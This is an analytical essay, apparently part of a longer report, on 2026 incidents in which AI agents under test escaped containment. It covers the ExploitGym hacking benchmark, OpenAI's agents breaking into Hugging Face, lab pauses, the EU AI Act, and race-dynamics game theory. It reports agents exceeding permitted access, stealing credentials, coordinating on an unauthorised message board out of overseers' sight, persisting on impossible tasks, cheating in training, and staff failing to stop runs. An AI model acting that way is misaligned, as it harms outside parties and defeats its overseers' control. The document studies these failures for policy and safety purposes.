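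Paying for the test isn't much of a sacrifice for a company either. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT‑5.5 cost about $35 per task, which comes to roughly $31,000 for the whole benchmark. Longer runs cost more, but staff time and the consequences of an accident are greater burdens on a company.

Many of those consequences fall on people outside the company whose choice caused them. OpenAI suffered embarrassment and delay, but the models entered Hugging Face's servers and took its credentials. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality. A company that bears only part of the harm from an accident has too little reason to prevent it, even if it is running the test for admirable reasons. Barnes gives a good reason to think a lab might test for the public's benefit, but that doesn't mean it will test carefully.

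### ExploitGym as a scientific instrument

ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's models were attempting in July, looks much more like academic research than product development. Its lead authors work at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State University and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are co-authors. The academics designed the benchmark and its methods, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

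The 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each task, the model receives the program's code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then run its own code on the target and prove it by retrieving a hidden flag. The attempt succeeds only if an AI judge also confirms, from the record of the attempt, that the exploit used the supplied flaw.

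Wang and colleagues' main results, with a limit of two hours per task, were:

| Model | Flags retrieved | Successes | Successes with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT‑5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

The last column covers only tasks that the model had already solved with the defences off. It is useful to defenders because it shows that ordinary protections stopped about seven in ten of Mythos Preview's exploits and eight in ten of GPT‑5.5's, but are no longer enough by themselves. The difference between GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑5.5 gives an idea of how quickly the ability was growing. Governments and software maintainers would want to know these things even if no lab sold a security product.

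The figure for Mythos Preview may be slightly too high. For most models, two judges, one built on OpenAI's software and one on Anthropic's, assessed each apparent success, and people settled disagreements. The experiments run with Anthropic used only the Anthropic judge. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 attempts, the OpenAI judge matched the experts every time, while the Anthropic judge wrongly accepted two exploits that had used an unrelated flaw. Errors at that rate would not change the ranking much, if at all.

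More seriously, nobody knows which tasks are possible. Some flaws cannot be turned into exploits, and the benchmark lacks known solutions for some tasks. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports an estimate from ExploitGym's designers that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with the standard defences off, which would leave about 270 to 360 impossible tasks. OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved, so together they had solved about 78%, more than the designers thought possible. The designers may have been too pessimistic, or OpenAI's looser scoring may have counted solutions that the published rules would reject.

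Impossible tasks do little harm when researchers only want to compare models, because they lower every model's score. They matter more when models are very persistent. During the July break-in, OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board to share what they had found, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 impossible ones. A test that includes impossible tasks and rewards only success gives a model no acceptable way to stop. OpenAI now says it is training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

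Other criticism concerns the rule that an exploit must use the supplied flaw. David Spies, whose analysis Astral Codex Ten quotes, complains that the designers knew their tasks had unintended solutions and left them in, relying on an AI judge to reject them afterwards. Astral Codex Ten overstates the problem when it adds that a model that sees two ways in has to guess which one the designers intended, since the prompt quoted in *Brief notes* includes the requirement that the exploit "must rely on the given vulnerability", and the task identifies that vulnerability. It remains unclear how much reliance is enough, because Wang and colleagues found that models often began with the supplied flaw and then moved to a more powerful one nearby. The two judges disagreed about 19 of 313 attempts, or 6%, so the rule is somewhat vague but hardly arbitrary.

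OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag and did not apply the rule about method. The agents had read the published paper online and believed that they also needed the right method, so many of them kept attacking Hugging Face for days after obtaining the flag, though they gained nothing by it. This was a fault in how OpenAI ran the benchmark, since it could have told the models how it would score them.

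### Ability and risk

Even a perfect version of ExploitGym would measure what a model can do, not how much harm is likely to follow. Harm also depends on who can use the model, how well targets are defended and whether the model stays within its instructions. The benchmark's headline results come from targets with standard defences turned off and no security team responding to the attack. Wang and colleagues say that a higher score does not mean a better or safer model.

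*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes tests of dangerous capability from tests of misalignment. A model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for instance if it faithfully helps a criminal.

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a capability score can leave out how an agent got its result. OpenAI would have given an agent that stole the flag the same score as one that did the work honestly. *Brief notes* argues that the break-in took no more skill than GPT‑5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were already known to have. If so, the important discovery was about the models' behaviour, and evaluators made it by accident.

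A lab needs to know how skilled a model is to judge how much damage its misbehaviour could do, so critics would go too far in concluding that labs concentrate on measuring capability because they sell it. But if labs measure capability for safety, they should also act on the results. OpenAI had applied its knowledge of GPT‑5.5's skill to the filters on the public model, but not fully to its own test environment, which relied on a package-installation service in which the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but it should have expected models that were good at finding unknown flaws to find some there.

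### What the pauses cost

Both labs stopped some work after the incidents. A pause could be evidence of a lab's priorities if a lab without them would have been unwilling to give up as much. The strength of that evidence therefore depends on what the lab gave up.

OpenAI gave up little by halting the research model that did most of the damage, because only a small number of staff and no customers had been using it. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that work involving that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Almost any company would shut down an experiment that had just attacked another business.

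Sam Altman's statement to the podcaster Patrick O'Shaughnessy that OpenAI had paused training was potentially more significant, though he did not make clear how much training he meant. Forkast reported a pause on "that model". Astral Codex Ten noted that the pause might cover one model or all of them, but still counted it as evidence against the theory that the incident was a marketing stunt, because a company would not invent an incident that forced it to stop training. The blog added that this argument assumed both that Altman was telling the full truth and that OpenAI had not needed to rearrange its chips anyway.

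OpenAI later said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Nolan (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work. It described the cost and the research delays as significant but gave no figure.

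Any delay was more expensive for OpenAI because, as ThePrint points out, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had fallen behind Anthropic in annualised revenue. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". OpenAI had nonetheless launched Astra by the autumn. Outsiders don't know the original launch date, so they can't tell how much momentum it gave up.

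Anthropic's pause was broader in some respects. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began searching its records for incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training, and that it suspended outside testers' cyber evaluations of unreleased models for longer than it suspended its own evaluations. Nolan reports that the training pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks. Anthropic revealed the training pause only around the beginning of September, so the pause brought no publicity while it lasted and was probably not meant mainly for show.

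Pausing the runs may still have cost little. Chips that are not training one model can train another or serve customers, and Anthropic was spending heavily on short-term computing power that quarter. If it used the idle chips to serve paying customers, it recovered part of the cost. The cost would be easier to estimate with records of how much computing time each lab had set aside for the paused runs, what it did with that time instead, and whether any launch was delayed.

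A lab that cared only about profit would also have had reason to stop, since a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and much stricter regulation. The short pauses are therefore good evidence that the labs were not indifferent to the danger, but they don't show whether the motive was concern for the public or business prudence. OpenAI's hold on its largest run is somewhat better evidence, because it outlasted the general pause and delayed work that future products might depend on.

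Barnes also credits OpenAI for its policy of not penalising a model in training when the model's written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. Such penalties make the reasoning look better, but they may only teach the model to hide the intention. As a result of the policy, the models' reasoning contained many embarrassing passages about the break-in, some of which OpenAI published. Customers would hardly have noticed if the company had taken the easier course of penalising such reasoning, so its choice is hard to explain as salesmanship.

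### The training that created the ability

The main objection to the safety account is that it explains the testing but not the training, which may be product work. Similarly, crash tests are real safety work, but they don't explain why companies build cars.

OpenAI's technical report says it trained the research model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other capabilities. Customers want both from agents that take on long programming jobs. Both also contributed to the break-in, in which agents kept working on hopeless tasks and shared their discoveries with one another. OpenAI also found that agents had learned during training to cheat and probe their surroundings, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Measuring the abilities of an existing model would not have required any of this training.

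OpenAI can reply that the main model was never meant for the public, as it said in an update to its first notice and has repeated since. That rules out the simplest commercial explanation, that the company was rushing this model to market, but the work could still have had a commercial purpose, since a company can try a training method on a prototype and use what it learns in the next product. Astral Codex Ten suggests another possibility, that labs keep some models mainly to generate training data for others. OpenAI has confirmed that models derived from this one existed, but not that any was going to become a product.

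GPT‑5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data, though it played a smaller part than the prototype. Later, a different internal model from the same family as Astra used material left behind by the earlier attack to gain administrator access to an OpenAI system. OpenAI says this model was not intended for release either and that its later-stage training differed from Astra's.

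The statement also makes OpenAI's reason for testing harder to apply. If the purpose was to choose safeguards for release, a model that would never be released didn't need the test. Testing it could still be sensible for two other reasons. Employees were using the model, and a model used only inside a company can still harm outsiders, as this one did. A lab can also use a prototype's scores to anticipate the abilities of its next product, but the more it relies on this reason, the more closely it ties the prototype to its products.

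Safety research better explains why OpenAI tested the research model than why OpenAI trained it. It also explains the training if OpenAI's internal plans from before the break-in describe the model mainly as a way to study how persistent agents misbehave. If the plans instead describe features for future agents, safety research explains only the tests.

### Research under the EU AI Act

Whether this work was research also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. But the Act exempts some research, and two of its provisions could protect the labs.

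Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Because Article 2(8) depends on timing rather than purpose, a company testing a future product purely for profit could qualify under it as easily as a university could.

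Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering work done before any deployment, including experiments, the training of a base model and later training to improve it. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) similarly argue that the summer's incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests.

The opposing argument is that a developer can fail in its duty to assess risk even while doing internal research. The Commission would ask whether the company had properly considered that its models might escape, and the fact that they escaped from a test would not excuse the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's thinking made this argument to Bloomberg.

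Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a model internally, which offers another way around the exclusion. OpenAI's employees were using the research model, which might count as deployment. But they were using it for research, so OpenAI could rely on Article 2(6). It would then have to show that the purpose was solely scientific, and any plan to use the results in products would make that harder. GPT‑5.6 Sol is a simpler case, because OpenAI's first notice distinguished it from the "pre-release model", and a company can hardly claim to be testing a model before release if customers already have it.

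The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory and does not easily cover an accidental escape, although it sounds like what happened at Hugging Face.

The Commission has begun to test these arguments. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

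Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the two companies' replies.

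## The case that competition, more than profit, forces risky choices

A lab that wants to be careful may still hurry, because a rival could overtake it while it takes precautions. On this view, the risky choices of 2026 came more from competition than from anyone's greed, and replacing the executives would change little because their successors would face the same rivals. Many people inside the labs think this, including several chief executives. They know the pressures better than outsiders do, but they also have a motive to believe an explanation that blames nobody in particular.

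### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by AI risk researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the problem mathematically as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability score and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the model subtracts the safety level from the capability score, and the team with the highest result wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth something in between, depending on the teams' enmity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much they mind losing to each other.

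If every team knows every score, the leader's best safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by lowering its own safety level to overtake.

More teams raise the risk because they tend to narrow the gap between first and second place. More information can raise it too. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front, while a team that doesn't know where it stands may be sacrificing safety for nothing, since it may already be well ahead or hopelessly behind. For two teams with maximum enmity and scores equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows any scores, including their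 own, and an average of 67% if everybody knows them all. With five teams the figures are 80% and 83%.

OpenAI reportedly trained more aggressively after seeing the acclaim for Claude Mythos Preview, which would be an example of this information effect if true. But the theoretical model describes a single race with one winner, and a disaster that ruins everyone. Real labs release new AI models several times a year, and the break-ins of 2026 mainly hurt outsiders.

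Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated the problem more like an ordinary business dispute, in which each company would gain if all were careful but has reasons not to be. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, and if they would gain a lot when everyone is careful and lose a lot when everyone rushes. They also argued that cooperation is more likely if a company would lose little by being careful while others rush, and gain little by rushing while others are careful.

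### A worked example

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that two labs share a market worth 100. If they are equally careful, each gets 50. If only one hurries, it ships first and takes 70. A lab that hurries has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it 60 and outsiders 300.

A hasty lab's expected loss from an accident is 6. Haste is therefore worth 64 to it when its rival is careful, and 44 when its rival hurries too:

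| The lab's choice | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 50 | 30 |
| Haste | 64 | 44 |

Each lab does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and each ends with 44 instead of 50. They split the market as they would have if both had been careful, but each now also bears the risk of an accident. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders fare much worse than the labs, with an expected loss of 60, or 30 from each lab.

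Customers could change the result by buying less from hasty labs. If a hasty lab with a careful rival got less than 56 of the market, it would earn less than 50 from haste. Being careful would also become the better response to a hasty rival, because the careful lab would keep more than 44. But customers can only respond this way if they can see which labs are hasty, and those buying a coding agent can't inspect the seller's test environment.

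In a single round, a lab that is certain of its rival's caution still gains 14 by hurrying, so trust alone doesn't help unless the labs face the same choice repeatedly. If each lab then stays careful until the other hurries, and hurries for good after that, the lab that hurries first gains 14 once and loses 6 in every later round. After three more rounds it is worse off. This deters hurrying only if each lab can find out what the other is doing, which gives labs a selfish reason to accept outside inspectors.

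The example offers less support for the idea that a lab can value safety and still have no choice but to hurry. Suppose a lab counts harm to outsiders as fully as its own losses. Its loss from haste is then 36 instead of 6, and it does better by being careful whatever its rival does. Making the lab legally liable for that harm would have the same effect. Such a lab would hurry only if it believed its own success was good enough for the world to make the extra 20 points of market share worth more than 36, or 1.8 times their cash value.

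In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers until its rivals copy them. He thinks this works better when the company is in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A safety-minded lab may therefore race because it trusts itself more than its rivals. If several labs each believe they are the best one to win, they will all hurry, even though most of them must be wrong.

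### How to tell a race from a search for profit

If competition is the cause, a nonprofit or a government laboratory in the same race would cut corners too. The 100 in the example could stand for military advantage, or for influence over how people use AI, and the calculation would be the same. A company without rivals would already have the whole market, so it would lose 6 by rushing and gain nothing.

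This prediction is hard to test because no nonprofit without investors is now competing at the frontier. OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao has compared the race to the Manhattan Project, which had no shareholders (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. AISI's accidents during testing don't settle the question either, because AISI doesn't build frontier models and so isn't competing in the race.

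The race view also predicts that labs will welcome limits that bind everyone, because each would rather have 50 than 44. This prediction is easier to check, but a lab that cared only about money would have the same preference. A lab's support for a shared limit therefore suggests that it feels trapped, but we can't tell from that support whether it is worried about people or about its revenue.

A lab's opposition to a common limit is more informative. Suppose haste also makes the market grow, so that two hasty labs share 120 instead of 100. Each gets 60, less 6 for accidents, which leaves 54, compared with 50 if both were careful. Such labs would oppose any common limit, although outsiders would still lose 60. Because these labs earn more by racing than they would if both were careful, competition does not excuse their haste.

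A lab's competitive position also affects how it views a limit. The leader may favor one that preserves its lead. A lab further behind may oppose the limit for that reason, or may support it in the hope of catching up while the leaders wait.

### The letter of July 2026

In early June, Anthropic raised the idea of a shared slowdown, provided that other leading developers agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that the company had filed confidentially to go public only days earlier, and that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". Most people outside the industry could reasonably treat the proposal as one company's position.

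The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July and reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), had much wider support. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It says that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

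*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Amodei, at least four of Anthropic's other founders, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. According to figures that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the headcounts come from LinkedIn.

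Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign the letter. Altman's absence means little, because OpenAI endorsed the letter and he told reporters that the company had helped shape its wording. Anthropic also endorsed it. According to Mowshowitz, xAI was the only leading lab conspicuously missing from the list.

The letter is good evidence that people who build these systems feel pushed by their competitors. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that there are incentives to go as fast as possible even when there are risks, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no single developer is willing to stop alone. Neither had an obvious commercial reason to say so. But people who feel this pressure were more likely to sign, and even at Anthropic, over 90% of employees did not. Signers may also find it more comfortable to blame rivals than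 their own managers.

The letter is much weaker evidence that labs would accept binding limits. It commits nobody to anything, and a company could endorse it without giving up any work or revenue. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, called it "softpedaling". He objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" cover both today's break-ins and the possible end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and sensible, because a blunter letter would have had fewer important signatures. He is probably right, but wording that lets people with different views sign also makes it harder to infer what any of them would accept.

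### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

In a letter dated 4 September and hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to go beyond preparation and immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development. They blamed the danger on the labs' "rush to build highly capable AI systems" before solving safety problems.

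About a week later, Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. He therefore treats profit and competition as parts of one cause, while defenders of the labs often separate them. He had become convinced that better safety work was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

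The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and left the other two until others joined.

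The race view predicts this. Hosting an evaluator takes little time away from development, while a limit on progress could make a lab lose its lead, so only the limit has to wait for competitors. Amodei makes a similar point when he argues that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a company that wanted to look responsible without giving anything up would have divided the plan in the same place. Giving evaluators real access does carry some risk, though, because they can publish findings that embarrass the company.

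Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Neither Musk nor Hassabis had signed the July letter, so its list of signatories was a poor guide to their opinions.

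Two executives publicly disagreed that competition forces labs to take risks. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg's argument that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, partly because it faces significant liability if they cause harm. If he is right, the race does not force anyone to be careless. In the worked example, haste would stop being worthwhile only if an accident cost the lab itself more than 200, instead of 60. Meta's own model had broken into another company during testing that summer, so the existing incentive had not been enough to make Meta secure its test.

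Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that market forces made new laws unnecessary. He may sincerely believe that innovation and safety go together, but Nvidia is the clearest case of a company that benefits from a faster race, because it sells chips to nearly all the competing AI developers and tends to sell more when they hurry.

### What the companies then did

Statements of support are easy to make, and the following weeks offered a better test. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It refers vaguely to future laws but essentially leaves the companies to police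 themselves. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start". Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, but their companies could sign the accord because it did not commit them to one.

That same day, OpenAI announced a series of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman also said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay is better evidence of restraint, since a listing brings money and pressure for quick results. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it did not have to forgo funding while it waited.

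On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, an estimate METR had made with access to internal data. Those who blame competition will say that Anthropic could not slow down while others sped up, and those who blame the profit motive will point out that the company was about to sell shares. The acceleration fits both explanations equally well. It is hard to reconcile mainly with the view that the September essay described what Anthropic was about to do.

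At the end of November, Anthropic accepted a limit that its rivals had not. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei, its CEO, calls this an experiment and a first small step. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow. Amodei also disclosed a delay to training (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

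Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the promise is hopelessly inadequate. He earlier compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and that the driver ought to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so six 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks. The real delay may be shorter, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model for the same research.

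The wait is still a small problem for the strictest version of the race view, in which no lab can delay at all unless the others do too. A larger problem is Amodei's claim, in his follow-up essay, that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points. If so, it repeatedly did what competition supposedly prevents and still stayed ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model allows for this, since a leader can use its lead for safety. But the leader then chooses how much of its lead to use, and competition explains only why that amount is limited.

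### The dispute over stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes the fullest case against one lab stopping by itself. He estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, and even that assumes the company could keep its staff and computers idle. He thinks the researchers would more probably take jobs elsewhere and the cloud providers would find other customers. Progress might even speed up, because the leading project would then have more of the world's talent and chips. The most careful lab would also lose its influence on governments, and other companies would take its collapse as a warning never to listen to people who worry about AI.

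Alexander still wants labs to say publicly that they would slow down if their competitors did, even at the risk of an antitrust lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued over the September statements. Alexander also wants labs to lobby for a coordinated slowdown, persuade the public, and have staff work out how each side could check that the others were complying. He asks them to take "merge-and-assist" clauses seriously, which are promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building very powerful AI and to help it instead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's terms, such a promise lowers enmity, and nobody has a reason to cut safety when there is no enmity.

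Amodei's reason for not stopping is mainly geopolitical. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication *Transformer*, says in comments Alexander quotes that Washington could fairly easily solve the problem of competition between American companies by regulating them all. He says a deal with China would be much harder because neither country could be sure the other was keeping it.

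The problem with the argument that "others would do it anyway" is that every lab can make it. If each of a dozen developers contributes less than 10% of the progress, each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, even though together they produce all of it. Even a tenth can matter. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and someone who believes that should value even a delay of a few months.

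The argument also suits companies that would want to race anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares. He would not let the company set the pace even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Neither objection shows that the race is imaginary. But a company that profits from racing would describe its situation in the same words as one that hates racing, so the description should count for little unless the company also gives something up to change the situation.

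Alexander is probably right that a leading lab would achieve little by closing down. But his argument is about how fast the whole field advances, and much of what went wrong in 2026 had nothing to do with that. If OpenAI had contained its models in July, they would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever Anthropic or any Chinese lab was doing. In the worked example, a lab that chooses care while its rival hurries gives up 14 and cuts the expected harm to outsiders from 60 to 30. Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

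Competition is therefore a better excuse for some risks than for others. It can explain why a lab trains a more capable model this year instead of next, since the lab could lose customers, staff and influence by waiting. It is a much less convincing reason for leaving a dangerous test unmonitored, unless monitoring would have slowed the lab enough to affect its competitive position.

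## The 2026 testing incidents as evidence of what labs put first

During 2026, models under test at several organisations reached outside systems without permission. For each test, staff had to decide what to monitor, when to stop, when to restart and whom to tell. Those decisions are better evidence of priorities than the public statements that followed, because staff made most of them before they knew outsiders would ask. But to judge the decisions fairly, we need to know what staff knew at the time and what they would have given up by being more careful, and the organisations have published little about either.

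### OpenAI's decisions from May to July

OpenAI has given the most detailed account of what its staff did. In late May an internal team saw that an agent had gained forbidden internet access and was using a message board that agents had set up for themselves. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom it told or whether anyone considered pausing the work. If the team told nobody with authority, the warning got lost and there was no decision to explain.

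On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using a message board and had found a route into other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not say why. This decision is the most revealing in the chronology because the staff understood roughly what was happening and let it continue.

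A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the staff may have taken the alert for a normal side effect of the work. They may also have been reluctant to waste the time and computing power that go into an expensive run, or unsure that they had the authority to end one. Only the reluctance to waste a run would be even loosely commercial. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that authority was part of the problem. It also now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so if the rule had been in place and staff had rated the alert that severe, they would have stopped the run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

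The agents' activity overloaded the software service they were using, and it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline. That decision is easy to explain, since the service was both broken and compromised. OpenAI's statement that the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance is more puzzling, because responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. This suggests poor communication within the company more than a financial motive.

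OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, again without giving a reason for the timing. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the new ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents, with further batches on 10 and 11 July. By just after midnight on 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet.

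OpenAI could have restarted with a few agents and had someone watch them, as it did with its training runs later that summer. The size of the restart is the best sign in this chronology that OpenAI put speed ahead of caution. Staff may have believed they had fixed the problem, but they had just learned that their agents could find unknown flaws in this service, and they had good reason to expect more of them.

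It is weaker evidence of a commercial motive, because no known launch depended on the results. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the commercial model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Commercial pressure can get a lab into the habit of moving quickly even when nothing commercial is at stake, but an outsider can't tell that habit from overconfidence.

### Detection and disclosure

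The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. For about a week, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It began to find out on 19 July, when another security alert led staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI itself. Staff stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon afterwards and blocked the benchmark on 20 July.

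OpenAI found evidence on 20 July linking its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next. It said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what models could now do. The speed looks creditable, especially compared with Google's weeks of silence about its own cases, though OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet for long because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

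This is also the only decision in the sequence with a visible commercial element, the notice's invitation to apply for OpenAI's cyber programme. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the notice "very obviously a PR announcement first" and an apology second. He may be right about the tone, which would show that OpenAI tried to benefit from the incident afterwards, as most companies would. It would not show why staff let the run continue in June.

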